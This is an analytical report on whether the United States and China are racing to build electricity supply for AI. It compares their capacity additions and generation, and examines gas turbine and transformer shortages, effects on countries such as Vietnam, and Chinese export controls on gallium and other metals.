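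A new data centre in Ireland must now provide generation or storage equal to the maximum power it requests from the grid, and its owner must also develop additional renewable supply. Grid operators have to consider whether the site is in a congested part of the grid. The back-up plant takes part in the electricity market, so it can help supply the rest of the country when power is short. McGeady and Riess note that the plant may burn gas if the owner reports the emissions.

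Ireland's rule closely resembles the promise to "build, bring, or buy" power that Trump obtained from American companies. Ireland uses its rule to slow the growth of data centres and protect the grid, while Trump presents the promise as a way to speed up that growth without angering voters. The Irish regulator can enforce its rule, but the American promise is voluntary. PJM's own version, a "bring your own new capacity" rule, was among the proposals that FERC rejected.

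Some American politicians want to slow construction too. A video accompanying *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* (Dorsey and Wagoner, 2026) describes a one-year ban on AI construction by Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York. The article is an opinion piece opposing such limits, so it is a weak source for what the ban covers. Local resistance is better documented. It blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in one quarter of 2025, and that was probably not the peak, because Li and Chi quote later research that puts the figure above $130 billion.

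This opposition became an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. It matters for the comparison with oil because voters were weighing AI against their own electricity bills. In a war, a government can ask households to use less so that the army has enough. Trump instead promised households lower bills and a surplus of power. PBS reported that at the July signing of his pledge he said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period", but he evidently did not think this would persuade people to pay more for electricity.

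### Officials, lobbyists and state media

Few of the many people who compare American and Chinese electricity can commit a government to a policy, and the officials who make the comparison are mainly in Washington. The Action Plan makes it, and Trump has promised to match China's construction. News From The States reported that he also contrasted American rules with those of the Chinese government, which he said requires no environmental studies or permits. The outlet also quoted a statement that supported the House bill on electricity costs and called for the energy infrastructure to "outcompete adversaries like Communist China".

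Companies made the comparison at about the same time. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), published in the month of the Action Plan, warned that China had connected more than 400 GW in a year, while the United States had connected several dozen. The company asked for federal land, faster environmental reviews and loans for makers of grid equipment. Trump's permitting order contains similar measures, but the overlap does not show who persuaded whom, since officials and companies had already been discussing the same obstacles. OpenAI's "electron gap" came later, so its lobbyists were repeating what the White House already believed.

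Anthropic's figures also weaken the case for matching China. Anthropic estimated that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. China had added eight times that in a single year, for all purposes. The United States could therefore meet AI's needs, as Anthropic estimated them, while building far more slowly than China.

In China, the comparisons appear mostly in state media. In the *Global Times*, Li and Chi describe electricity as a weakness that limits how fully the United States can use its better chips, and abundant power as a ticket to the finals of the AI race. The newspaper often reflects official thinking, and the article is good evidence of how China likes to present itself, but it does not set a target or a budget. It also portrays China as ahead in electricity, and a government that believes this has less reason to react to American construction.

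In Richardson's terms, the change in American policy in the Action Plan may owe more to a jump in domestic demand for electricity than to a reaction to China. The administration did give China's grid as a reason, but China had been building quickly for two decades, and Washington became alarmed only when American companies began to run short of power.

A defender of the race thesis could answer that the gap in electricity output between the United States and China is old but AI made it dangerous, and that a government may react to its rival's overall position as well as its latest move. This argument is reasonable and would explain why the Action Plan appeared in 2025 rather than 2015. It would be more convincing if the United States had set a target based on China's output and funded the effort to reach it.

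### Racing, courting and restraining

Geopolitical Futures' *The Great Data Center Race* describes a worldwide contest that includes Canada, Brazil and the Nordic countries, and compares access to compute and power with access to oil. Huntington would have asked which of these countries were responding to each other. Most of them are offering power to the same American companies, so they are competing for investment.

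| Government | Main stated reason | Money or legal power | Result by late 2026 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI dominance, China's grid, lower bills | Emergency powers, federal land, permits; companies pay for power | Orders and voluntary pledges; new connection rules still proposals | Races in words, partly in action |
| China | Cheaper computing, regional balance, independence in chips | National planning, local power discounts | Much new computing in the west | Large effort, little sign of reaction to US power |
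| France | Investment, use of surplus nuclear power | Prepared sites, 2% annual growth in generation; mostly private money | Large projects announced | Courts investment |
| Japan | Energy security, new demand | Support for reactors, incentives on location | Nuclear policy reversed | Prepares for demand |
| European Union | Technological independence | About €30 billion planned | Gigafactories still planned | Courts investment, with some talk of a race |
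| Ireland | A reliable grid | Binding rule on generation or storage | Rule adopted; Dublin pause continues | Restrains demand |
| Singapore and the Netherlands | Scarce land and power | Permits | A few sites approved in Singapore; large Dutch sites confined to two places | Restrain demand |

Only the United States and China come close to meeting the definition of an energy race, and each meets a different part of it. American leaders say they want more electricity because China has it, but they have committed little public money and have left most of the construction to companies. China's government plans on a scale that could count as effort, but it started for domestic reasons and has reacted mainly to American limits on chips.

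If Chinese planners react as Colin Gray thought Soviet planners did, the projection of 800 TWh for 2030 could partly reflect a reaction to the United States. Finding out would require knowing what Chinese planners expected before the American build-out began and why they changed their minds.

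## Power plants built in the United States and China

China added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW, according to OpenAI's letter. These figures are the most quoted evidence for an energy race. China's lead grew in 2025, but capacity is a poor measure of how much electricity each country gained, and China built most of its new capacity for reasons other than AI.

### The count since 2024

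China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026), a Bloomberg article. American developers added 53 GW, the most in any year since 2002, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). China therefore added about ten times as much as the United States, up from about eight times.

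These totals don't count the same things. The American total includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any. The Chinese total of 543 GW excludes batteries, of which China added about 62 GW, according to Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026). The American total also leaves out small solar systems, mostly on rooftops, which the Chinese total includes. Electrek (2026) puts these at 6.3 GW for 2025. With small solar included and batteries excluded, the American total is about 44 GW, and China's lead rises to twelve to one.

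The gap then narrowed sharply. In February 2026, American developers planned to add a record 86 GW during the year. China added 250 GW in the first nine months (Lin 2026, *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉*). The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, had forecast more than 400 GW for the whole year (廖 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*), but by October it expected a little over 350 GW (每日经济新闻 2026, *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦*).

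| Capacity added | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 429 GW | 543 GW | Over 350 GW (forecast) |
| United States | 51 GW | 53 GW | 86 GW (planned) |
| China's lead | 8 to 1 | 10 to 1 | About 4 to 1 |

### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

Critics of these figures usually object that China builds mostly solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt. One can test this objection by multiplying the capacity of each type of plant by its running hours, the number of hours at full power that would produce its actual yearly output.

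The Chinese averages for 2025 come from *2026年电力行业分析* (2026), an industry review by the credit-rating agency 联合资信. The solar and wind additions come from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), and the coal additions come from Carbon Brief's *Rush for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (2026).

| Source | Added in China in 2025 | Running hours | Output in a full year |
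|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 1,088 | 343 TWh |
| Wind | 119 GW | 1,979 | 236 TWh |
| Coal | 95 GW | 4,147 | 394 TWh |
| Hydro, nuclear and others | 14 GW | About 3,400 | 48 TWh |
| **Total** | **543 GW** | | **About 1,020 TWh** |

Solar makes up 58% of the new capacity but only a third of the potential output. Coal could produce more electricity than solar with less than a third of the capacity.

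The United States also builds mostly solar, however. Suppose its new solar farms run for 2,100 hours a year, its rooftop panels for 1,400, and the other 11 GW, mostly wind and gas, for 3,000:

$$27.2 \times 2{,}100 + 6.3 \times 1{,}400 + 10.8 \times 3{,}000 \approx 98{,}000\ \text{GWh} = 98\ \text{TWh}$$

China is still ahead by about ten to one, so the objection is correct about each country's total but changes the ratio between them only slightly.

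The ratio changes much more if we compare the electricity the two countries actually generated. China's generation rose by 488 TWh in 2025, according to Zhitongcaijing, less than half what the new plants could produce in a full year. Many of them opened partway through the year, and others replaced output from older plants. China added a record amount of coal capacity, yet its coal and gas plants together generated less than in 2024, and the average Chinese power plant ran for 312 fewer hours.

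Electrek's figures allow an estimate for the United States. Renewable output rose by 9.6% in 2025, and its share of all generation rose from 24.1% to 25.7%. Total generation must therefore have grown by a factor of

$$\frac{1.096 \times 24.1}{25.7} \approx 1.028$$

Growth of 2.8% on a base of about 4,300 TWh gave the United States roughly 120 TWh more electricity. China gained about four times as much, although it built ten times as much capacity. OpenAI's September blueprint contains a similar ratio for 2024, attributing more than half of the world's growth in electricity to China and 12% to the United States. However, OpenAI's slogan and letter relied on the capacity figures.

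The "electron gap" can therefore be four to one or twelve to one, depending on what one counts. Both ratios are large, but China also has a bigger and faster-growing economy to supply. China's electricity generation grew by 4.8% in 2025, compared with 2.8% in the United States.

A third possible measure is the power available at the busiest hour, which matters most to grid operators. The China Electricity Council estimated that the 400 GW it first expected China to add in 2026 would provide only about 100 GW of "effective" capacity, little more than enough to cover the growth in peak demand. By comparison, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in September 2025 that the United States needed 100 GW of firm power, available at any hour, within five years, according to Powell's *The 100 GW Mirage*. Powell, a blogger sceptical of American plans, thinks 30 to 40 GW is more realistic.

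OpenAI's comparison is most useful for nuclear power. According to the blueprint, 33 reactors are under construction in China and none in the United States. Chinese reactors ran for 7,809 hours in 2025, about seven times as long as solar panels, so 33 reactors of 1 GW each would generate as much electricity as nearly 240 GW of solar.

### What the electricity is for

Industry accounted for 48% of the growth in China's electricity use in 2025, services for 31% and households for 19%, according to Zhitongcaijing. Data centres are part of services, along with shops, offices and car charging, so their share of the growth must be well below 31%.

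The IEA forecast that Chinese electricity demand would grow by 5.5% in 2026, mainly because of manufacturing and electric cars. That now looks too high. Demand grew by 3.9% in the first nine months, and the China Electricity Council expects 4 to 4.5% for the year. Lin attributes the weak third quarter to a cool summer in the east and centre of the country, several typhoons, slower growth in heavy industry and a high figure the year before. Household use fell by 4.9% in that quarter.

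Estimates of how much of the growth comes from data centres vary widely for China:

| Estimate | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, early 2025 | Since 2022 | 3% | |
| IEA, early 2025 | To 2027 | About 6% | |
| BloombergNEF, cited in February 2026 | 2024–2030 | 6% | 38% |
| IEA, February 2026 | To 2030 | | About half |
| Rystad Energy, 2026 | 2025–2030 | About 8% | |
| National Energy Administration, October 2026 | 2025–2030 | About 23% | |

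The first two rows come from Ye's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (2025), and the IEA's American estimate comes from Down To Earth. The Rystad row is calculated from Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (2026), which forecasts that data centres' share of China's electricity consumption will rise from 1.2% to 2.3% while total demand grows by 3.9% a year.

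The 38% figure for the United States came from a forecast by BloombergNEF, a research firm, in which data centres would use almost 7% of American electricity in 2030. The firm now expects about 12%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). If the rest of its forecast is unchanged, data centres would account for more than half of American growth, rather than 38%.

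The highest Chinese estimate of data centres' electricity use is 800 TWh in 2030. The National Energy Administration, China's energy regulator, gave this projection at an October briefing covered by Xinhua. That is about 6% of demand, three times the share BloombergNEF expects. Official Chinese figures have been inconsistent before. Ye cites a report on a government website that put data centres' use at 200 TWh in 2020, and later government figures that put it at 77 TWh in 2022. Even under the regulator's projection, most of the growth in electricity demand would come from other users.

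### Did AI speed up China's building?

China's official year-end totals imply that it added about 175 GW of generating capacity in 2021, 190 GW in 2022 and 355 GW in 2023. The pace nearly doubled in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, so AI could easily look like the cause on a chart.

Power shortages explain the timing better than data centres do. China suffered a series of shortages in 2021 and 2022, and a construction spree followed, according to *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (Murtaugh, 2025). The IEA estimates that data centres accounted for only 3% of new demand at the time, so they could hardly have justified doubling the rate of construction.

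Rules on electricity prices also explain much of the 2025 record. Chinese solar and wind farms had long received fixed prices for their power. In June 2025, the government ended that system for new projects and required them to sell on the market, where prices fall when many panels produce at once. Developers hurried to finish projects before the change. They added 212 GW of solar in the first half of the year, according to Carbon Brief (2025), and only about 100 GW in the second.

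The slowdown that followed is the strongest evidence that AI does not determine how fast China builds power plants. In 2026, while companies built AI data centres faster than ever, China was on course to add about a third less capacity than the year before. It already had more plants than it could fully use. At the end of October its capacity was 10.9% higher than a year earlier, and the average plant had run for 214 fewer hours than in the same ten months of 2025, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026).

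Official plans don't suggest a rush either. In July 2026 the Chinese government set a target of at least 2,800 GW of wind and solar by 2030. China had 1,842 GW at the end of 2025, so it could reach the target by adding about 190 GW a year, less than half of what it added in 2025. It could also exceed the target, as it met its previous 2030 target six years early. Still, a government trying to outbuild a rival would probably have set a higher target.

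Coal fits the AI explanation slightly better, because coal plants can run at night. Chinese developers proposed a record 161 GW of new coal power in 2025, and Carbon Brief counts 291 GW at some stage between proposal and construction. But Carbon Brief attributes some of the proposals to payment rules that reward large coal units. The plants also face less demand. Coal-fired generation fell 4.0% year on year in July 2026, 4.6% in August and 1.9% in September, according to the National Energy Administration's October 2026 briefing.

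The Chinese state is building some power supply specifically for AI. By September 2026, local authorities had approved 12 projects to connect computing centres directly to wind or solar farms, Xinhua reports. These made up just over a tenth of such connections for all types of customer.

### A surplus is useful whatever its origin

China's spare power could help it in AI even if nobody built it for that purpose. Murtaugh reports that analysts at Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, expect China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what they expect all the world's data centres to need. David Fishman, a consultant on Chinese electricity, told Roytburg (2025) in *AI experts return from China stunned* that China's reserve margin (its capacity beyond peak demand) has never been below 80 to 100%, while American grids typically have 15%. He said Chinese officials welcome data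 centres as a way to "soak up oversupply".

Fishman's margin seems too generous if it includes solar panels, which produce nothing on a winter evening. In 2025 China's peak demand reached 1,508 GW. Leaving out solar, wind and batteries, it had 1,539 GW of coal, gas and other thermal plants, 448 GW of hydropower and 63 GW of nuclear:

$$\frac{1{,}539 + 448 + 63}{1{,}508} \approx 1.36$$

A margin of 36% is less than half of what Fishman claims, and breakdowns and dry rivers would reduce it further. The China Electricity Council still expects some areas to be short at peak times in extreme cold. Most of the year, though, China has a great deal to spare. Its thermal plants ran at 47% of their capacity in 2025. If they ran at 57%, they would generate

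$$1{,}539\ \text{GW} \times 0.10 \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \approx 1{,}350\ \text{TWh}$$

more each year, at the cost of burning more coal. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030.

The surplus also saves time, which is worth more than cheap electricity in the cost models. Fishman told Bloomberg that connecting a new data centre to the Chinese grid is "a non-issue", while some American utilities tell developers to wait for years. Powell says that cheap power and efficient software can partly make up for weaker chips.

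But China can't use the surplus for AI without chips, and it is short of them. In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds American data centres, predicted "more chips than we can turn on — except for China". Musk was warning about American power supply, but having few chips also makes it easier for China to power them all.

The two countries' shares of computing support the view that chips limit China more. Murtaugh cites Goldman's estimate that the United States has 44% of the world's data centre capacity of all kinds and China about a quarter. The Carnegie Endowment's report put the American share of advanced AI computing in 2025 at about three-quarters and China's at 14%.

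| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 44% | About 25% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Advanced AI computing | About 75% | 14% | 5.4 to 1 |

China has more power to spare than the United States, but its share of AI computing is little more than half its share of ordinary data centres. If electricity were the main limit, its share of AI computing should be at least as large. American export controls and China's difficulty in making advanced chips explain the gap much better than a shortage of power does. American companies also have more money to spend on AI, so chips may not account for all of the difference.

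The United States could take this lead while building slowly because AI needs only a fraction of the electricity that even a slow build-out adds. American grids have never connected more than 7.1 GW of data centre capacity in one year, according to Tom's Hardware. Running at 70% of capacity on average, those data centres would use about 44 TWh a year, less than half of what the plants added in 2025 could generate.

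It is less certain how long that will remain true. Goldman judged that eight of the 13 regional American grids were already at or below the critical level of spare capacity. BloombergNEF calculates that even if the United States connected 7.1 GW of data centres every year until 2035, it would fall 19 GW short of demand, though much of that demand comes from projects that developers may never build. BloombergNEF still expects the country to host 64% of the world's AI chips in 2033, measured by the power they draw. Its share of computing would be higher if other countries' chips were less efficient.

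China's power surplus would matter much more if China had enough chips to use it, and the United States could not quickly build a similar surplus in response.

### Does either country respond to the other?

In Richardson's model, two countries are in a race only if one changes how much it builds in response to the other. The two countries' additions have not moved together. China's rose by 27% in 2025, while American additions barely changed. In 2026 China's were set to fall by about a third, while the United States planned to increase its additions by 62%.

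The Chinese pricing reform is close to the kind of test needed for Richardson's equations, because it slowed construction in China for a reason unrelated to the United States. If American developers had been matching China, the slowdown should eventually have reduced their plans too. It did not do so in the first year. This is weak evidence against such matching, though, because developers made their plans for 2026 before the slowdown was visible, and American officials may care more about China's total capacity than about its latest additions.

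Domestic demand is enough to explain the American increase. The IEA attributes the growth in US electricity use in 2026 to data centres, air conditioning and industry. The increase is also unlikely to be a deliberate response to China, given the types of plant planned. Solar, batteries and wind make up 93% of the capacity planned for 2026, while gas accounts for only 6.3 GW. Yet President Trump opposes renewable energy, and his administration's policies have delayed or cancelled some clean energy projects. Michael Davidson, who studies American and Chinese energy policy at UC San Diego, described the government's actions to Bloomberg as "shooting ourselves in the foot".

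The best clue to whether China is reacting to the United States is a change in its forecasts. When Ye wrote in April 2025, the government expected data centres to consume 400 TWh in 2030. By October 2026 the regulator expected computing to consume 800 TWh. If the two figures cover the same sites, officials doubled their forecast within eighteen months, while American companies announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres. China could have been reacting to those plans, but Western forecasters were also raising their estimates, and China's own use of AI was growing. Total power plant construction in China slowed despite the higher forecast.

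Developers decide to build plants a year or more before completing them, and much earlier for nuclear. Monthly approvals and construction starts in both countries, broken down by type of plant, would therefore show these decisions sooner than completed plants do. Domestic need wouldn't explain any planned capacity beyond each government's own demand forecast from the same month. Records of which plants serve data centres would help separate AI's electricity demand from that of factories and cars.

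If that excess repeatedly rose soon after the other country announced new data centres or power plants, but not after announcements elsewhere, that would be good evidence of a reaction. The data would have to cover several years and include at least one revision of China's five-year plan. China's forecasts are the hardest part to obtain, because the government publishes occasional totals without explaining what changed.

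## Trade in fuel, equipment and electricity

Rivalry and denial are easiest to find in goods that cross borders, because a gas turbine delivered to Texas can't also go to Vietnam. Gas turbines have longer waits than any other energy equipment data centres use, and enough figures exist on orders and factory output to estimate how much one country's purchases delay deliveries to others.

### The queue for gas turbines

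A gas turbine burns gas to drive a generator. Three companies have taken about 90% of the orders for turbines above 100 MW since 2015: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. The figure comes from *Global gas turbine shortages add to LNG challenges* (2025), published by IEEFA, a research institute that favours renewable energy.

Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, but estimates of the total differ. JPMorgan counts about 100 GW, up from 57 GW in 2024, according to *燃气轮机第二梯队争抢AI电力缺口* (王 and 徐, 2026) in the Chinese business magazine *Caijing*. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) gives 130 GW for gas-fired plants, the most in 25 years. Both totals far exceed the roughly 64 GW a year that JPMorgan estimates factories can make. The bank expects another 120 GW of orders in 2026.

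Just after the pandemic a buyer could get a turbine in about two years. The wait is now five years or more, according to a Mitsubishi Power executive interviewed in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). His company is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. GE Vernova's figures imply a similar wait. By mid-2026 it had contracts for 116 GW, and it plans to make 24 GW a year by 2028:

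$$\frac{116\ \text{GW}}{24\ \text{GW a year}} \approx 4.8\ \text{years}$$

More than half of those contracts, 63 GW, are reservations, which hold a customer's place in the production schedule without a firm order. The 53 GW of firm orders alone would take 2.2 years to fill. The length of the queue therefore depends on how many reservations become orders, and many may not. Global Energy Monitor's *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world* (2026) counts 252 GW of American gas plants in development, of which more than a third, or at least 84 GW, would power data centres on site. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of such plants by 2030.

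One developer paid GE Vernova a non-refundable $25 million to reserve a turbine for 2030, and GE Vernova charges more for earlier dates, IEEFA reports. IEEFA also says that capital costs nearly tripled in two years, to about $2,400 per kilowatt. That estimate comes from the head of an American power company and appears to describe whole gas plants rather than turbines alone.

### How much of the delay comes from AI

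American buyers ordered 51 GW of large turbines in 2025, after averaging less than 10 GW a year over two decades, according to Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*. That is about half of JPMorgan's world total. If factories can make 64 GW a year, the American increase alone used up

$$\frac{51 - 10}{64} \approx 0.64\ \text{years},$$

or nearly eight months of the world's production. Everyone who ordered later has to wait that much longer, unless the factories expand or some of the buyers drop out.

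Data centres caused only part of this. Power plants built on site for them accounted for 21% of American turbine orders by value in 2025, according to the IEA. If their share of capacity was the same, these orders came to about 11 GW, or two months of world production. Another 43% of orders were for grid-connected plants in states with many data centres. Counting all of those as AI demand would raise the delay to about six months, which is an overestimate because the same states accounted for most of the country's turbine orders before the AI boom.

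Two months is still a lot for one type of customer. In *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power*, Gabbatiss (2026) uses IEA data to show that, since the start of 2025, more money has been committed to new gas turbines for on-site plants at American data centres than any other country has committed to new gas turbines. But buyers would face a queue for turbines even without these plants. Mitsubishi Power says Saudi Arabia has ordered more turbines than any country except the United States, and the Saudis mainly want to stop burning oil that they could export.

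### Did poorer countries lose their place?

Until 2023, most approvals of new gas plants were in countries that import gas. The United States and the Middle East now dominate orders for gas turbines, and the IEA says their demand limits how many are available elsewhere in the near term. Company reports collected by IEEFA show the same shift. Mitsubishi's turbine orders from Asia have fallen while those from the Americas and the Middle East have jumped, and about 60% of GE Vernova's order book is in the United States.

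The shortage also affects existing plants. Customers told the trade press that overhauls were taking 350 days instead of the usual 120. Small operators may suffer most, because manufacturers have reason to fulfill their largest contracts first.

Vietnam has the largest gap between the gas plants it plans and the turbines it has secured. It aims to have 22.5 GW of plants running on imported liquefied natural gas (LNG) by 2030. In September 2025 it had 1.6 GW, and IEEFA thought only one more LNG project, of 1.2 GW, was likely to have secured turbines. In the Philippines, developers had proposed 10.7 GW of gas plants and had probably not ordered turbines for any of them. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by 王 and 徐, expects Southeast Asia's six main markets to finish only 14.9 GW of their planned 53 GW of gas plants by 2030. For Vietnam, it expects 3.7 GW out of 29.4 GW.

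Most of these projects had other problems, though. Three Vietnamese developers signed preliminary turbine deals with General Electric in 2020, well before the shortage, and five years later their plants were still at the feasibility stage. Imported gas is expensive, local gas fields are declining, and investors dislike the guarantee they must put up to bid. A Vietnamese plant that had appointed its builder was able to sign for two Mitsubishi turbines in September 2025.

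The turbine shortage therefore further delays projects that are already late, but it doesn't explain why they were late. It will matter more as the other obstacles clear, because a developer that arranges its finance and fuel in 2027 may not get a turbine until the 2030s. The best evidence that data centre developers had outbid a poorer country would be a project that had everything else in place but lost its delivery date to a data centre. The order books show a change in who is buying, which is weaker evidence. Some American buyers also face delays, including a developer who told an industry group that he could not build a new gas plant until 2032.

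In 2025 companies approved a record amount of new LNG export capacity, more than 100 billion cubic metres a year, and nearly 90% of it was in the United States. The gas industry hopes to sell to countries such as Vietnam, but American data centres are buying turbines that those countries would need to burn American gas. This conflict makes sense only if separate companies are each bidding for what they need, rather than following a national strategy.

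Countries that can't get gas turbines can build renewables and batteries instead. One Vietnamese developer has asked to replace a planned 4.3 GW LNG plant with solar, wind and batteries, and in early 2026 the Philippines imported Chinese solar panels at triple the 2025 level. The IEA links these changes to the fuel crisis that followed the war in the Gulf, but they also make countries less dependent on getting turbines.

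Countries are not competing for solar panels. Chinese factories make more panels than the world will buy, and they sell them below cost. The IEA says the United States and India are increasingly shutting these manufacturers out. A government that wanted as much electricity as possible before its rival got ahead would have good reason to let the cheap panels in.

### The gas itself

Data centres in the United States also compete with foreign buyers for American gas. An S&P analyst expects LNG exports and data centres together to add a lot of demand, which could raise gas prices in some regions (S&P Global, *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000*, 2026).

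The IEA's forecast for on-site plants gives an idea of the amounts. Suppose 27 GW of them, the top of its range, run at half their capacity on average and turn half of the gas's energy into electricity. A billion cubic metres (bcm) of gas contains roughly 10 TWh, so they would burn

$$\frac{27 \times 0.5 \times 8{,}760}{0.5 \times 1{,}000} \approx 237\ \text{TWh of gas} \approx 24\ \text{bcm a year}.$$

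That is less than a quarter of the export capacity that companies approved in 2025 alone. Data centres could make American gas somewhat more expensive for foreign buyers, but at this scale they would not use up the gas that exporters plan to sell. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has been a far greater threat to gas importers.

### Transformers

Electricity passes through several transformers, which raise or lower its voltage, on its way from a power plant to a customer. The IEA puts the average wait for a transformer at two to three years. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), an opinion piece by a company founder, quotes an estimate by the consultancy PwC that the wait for large units in the United States can be as long as four years. Demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, and prices rose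 about 80% in five years.

*US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a Johns Hopkins University study that forecasts American supply falling well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030. The study's lead author, Yury Dvorkin, says that utilities have to outbid data centre developers, who can pay extra for speed, and that the higher price ends up on household bills. The competing buyers are often in the same county, where a data centre and a town's electricity supplier may want the same transformer, whichever country it comes from.

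The United States imports most of its large transformers, with Mexico and South Korea among the main suppliers, so American orders can also delay deliveries to buyers in other countries. Building more transformers at home would reduce this dependence only partly, because a transformer assembled in the United States may still contain foreign parts or steel. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* distinguishes this indirect exposure to trade from direct exposure. Dunlop says the mills that make the special steel for transformer cores are already at capacity.

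AI's share of the transformer shortage is harder to estimate than its share of turbine orders, because solar farms and batteries also need transformers and many existing ones are decades old and due for replacement. The shortage would exist without AI, although data centres can afford to pay more than most other buyers.

### Will new factories end the shortages?

High prices are already drawing investment. Siemens Energy is reopening a factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, that it shut in 2020 for lack of demand, and is spending $350 million on expansion there. Smaller manufacturers are growing faster. Ansaldo Energia of Italy has sold eight turbines for a project in Texas, its first for a new American power plant in 30 years, and Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, connects its return to the surge in demand. 王 and 徐 give the plans of three others:

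| Manufacturer | Output in 2025 | Planned output |
|---|---|---|
| Doosan Enerbility (South Korea) | 1.5 GW a year | 4.6 GW by 2028 |
| Baker Hughes (United States) | 1.3 GW a year | 3.6 GW by 2028 |
| Solar Turbines (United States) | 1.2 GW a year | 3 GW by 2030 |

Together they would add about 7 GW a year. Chinese companies are also selling abroad. In August 2026 Dongfang Electric shipped a large gas turbine to Cambodia. Poorer countries that can't get early delivery from the three big makers may therefore be able to buy from China instead. If many do, the American data centre boom will have helped Chinese manufacturers win customers.

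The big three turbine manufacturers are more cautious about expanding. A new production line for large turbines takes three to five years to build, and the manufacturers remember the last slump. Annual worldwide sales of large turbines fell from 249 in 2011 to about 110 around 2020, when the industry could have made nearly 400 a year. General Electric's power business cut more than 18,000 jobs between 2017 and 2019, and Siemens cut almost 9,000.

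Gas turbine makers may be right to hold back on expanding. JPMorgan expects the industry to be able to make 95 GW of turbines a year after 2030. Luckow expects a smaller expansion, and forecasts that new gas plants will peak at 96 GW in 2030 and then settle at around 60 GW a year. If JPMorgan is right about capacity and Luckow about demand, more than a third of the industry's capacity could be idle once demand settles. Wood Mackenzie thinks orders may peak as early as 2026, because developers have been ordering early to secure a place in the queue.

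Transformer makers are expanding too. Industrial Info Resources' *Investments in U.S. Transformer Manufacturing Aim to Meet Surging Demand* tracks about $2 billion of projects in the United States. The Johns Hopkins forecast of acute shortages in 2030 suggests these projects may not be enough.

The turbine shortage will therefore probably pass, but not until the early 2030s. Until then, a data centre company can pay for an early place in the queue. A Vietnamese utility usually can't pay as much, so it waits longer.

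### Minerals and batteries

New factories solve supply problems more slowly when one country refines most of a material and its government controls exports. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to quadruple by 2027. A rack of servers the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 homes. Handling so much power in so little space requires advanced power electronics, the devices that convert and control electricity. Some of them use gallium compounds, which can switch faster than silicon and waste less energy as heat. Data centres also need batteries because AI's power demand rises and falls abruptly. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030.

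China refines 80 to 90% of the world's gallium, silicon and rare earths, according to Van de Graaf. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and later extended the restrictions to tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum. Prices of many of these metals have spiked. The IEA reports that trade restrictions have also affected batteries and their components.

Van de Graaf describes the Chinese curbs as a response to American limits on advanced chips. The dates support him for some of the metals:

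| Chinese measure | What came shortly before | Dispute it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | American, Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines | Chips, including those for AI |
| Ban on sales of both to the United States, December 2024 | Tighter American chip controls, announced the day before | Chips, including those for AI |
| Controls on tungsten and four other metals, February 2025 | New American tariffs on Chinese goods | Wider trade |

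In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, China suspended its ban on sales of the metals to the United States for a year. This suggests it was using the metals to bargain. If it had wanted to hold back American data centres, it would have had little reason to suspend the ban while companies were building them faster than ever.

The restrictions are also poorly suited to cutting off electricity. Gallium is used in chips, radar and lighting as well as power equipment, and the IEA expects data centres to account for only a little over a tenth of gallium demand by 2030. A company that can't get gallium can usually use silicon devices instead. These are bulkier or less efficient, and its data centre would cost more to run but would still have power.

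The United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea have responded with recycling programmes and partnerships with resource-rich countries in Africa and Latin America. New mines alone won't end their dependence on China. Gallium is mostly a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and many countries have the ore but lack the plants to process it, as with enriched uranium. But manufacturers need only small quantities of gallium, so a government could keep a reserve to use until new refineries are ready.

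### If France kept its electricity

Countries can also compete for electricity directly where their grids are connected. France's net exports in 2024 were 89 TWh, mainly to Germany, Belgium, Britain, Italy and Switzerland. That is enough electricity for fourteen or fifteen 1 GW data centres. McGeady and Riess ask how the countries that rely on these exports would adapt.

Spread evenly over the year, 89 TWh is a supply of about 10 GW. If it stayed in France, prices in neighbouring countries would rise first, and their existing gas plants would run for longer. Replacing all of it with gas, at the same efficiency as before, would take about 18 billion cubic metres a year, much of which would have to come by ship. If existing plants were not enough, the neighbours would have to build new ones, and those that chose gas would join the queue for turbines.

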